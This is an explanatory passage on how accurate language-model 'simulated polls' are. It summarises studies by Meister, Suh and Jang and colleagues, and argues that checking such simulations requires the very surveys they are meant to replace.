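Simulated polls would be most useful where no survey exists, but researchers can't measure their accuracy there without running a new survey.

Meister and colleagues found that including real survey answers in the prompt brought models' output closer to the population. They asked 346 people how likely they were to read various well-known books, with each person rating 26. When the prompt only named the group, the five models exaggerated how much Democrats like to read. On average, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of answering "very unlikely", compared with 33% for real ones, and a 25% chance of answering "very likely", compared with 12%. Adding real ratings of similar books to the prompt reduced the error considerably, but collecting those ratings requires a survey.

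Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from surveys that were already public. Suh and colleagues tested their models on questions missing from the fine-tuning data, but the models' original training data may have included reports of the results. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a model's percentages in advance for a population without survey data. On the 25 Pew questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, their average distance from the survey was 0.34. Simulating individual people was less accurate on those questions, with an average distance of 0.49. The researchers could identify these 25 questions only because they had Pew's results.
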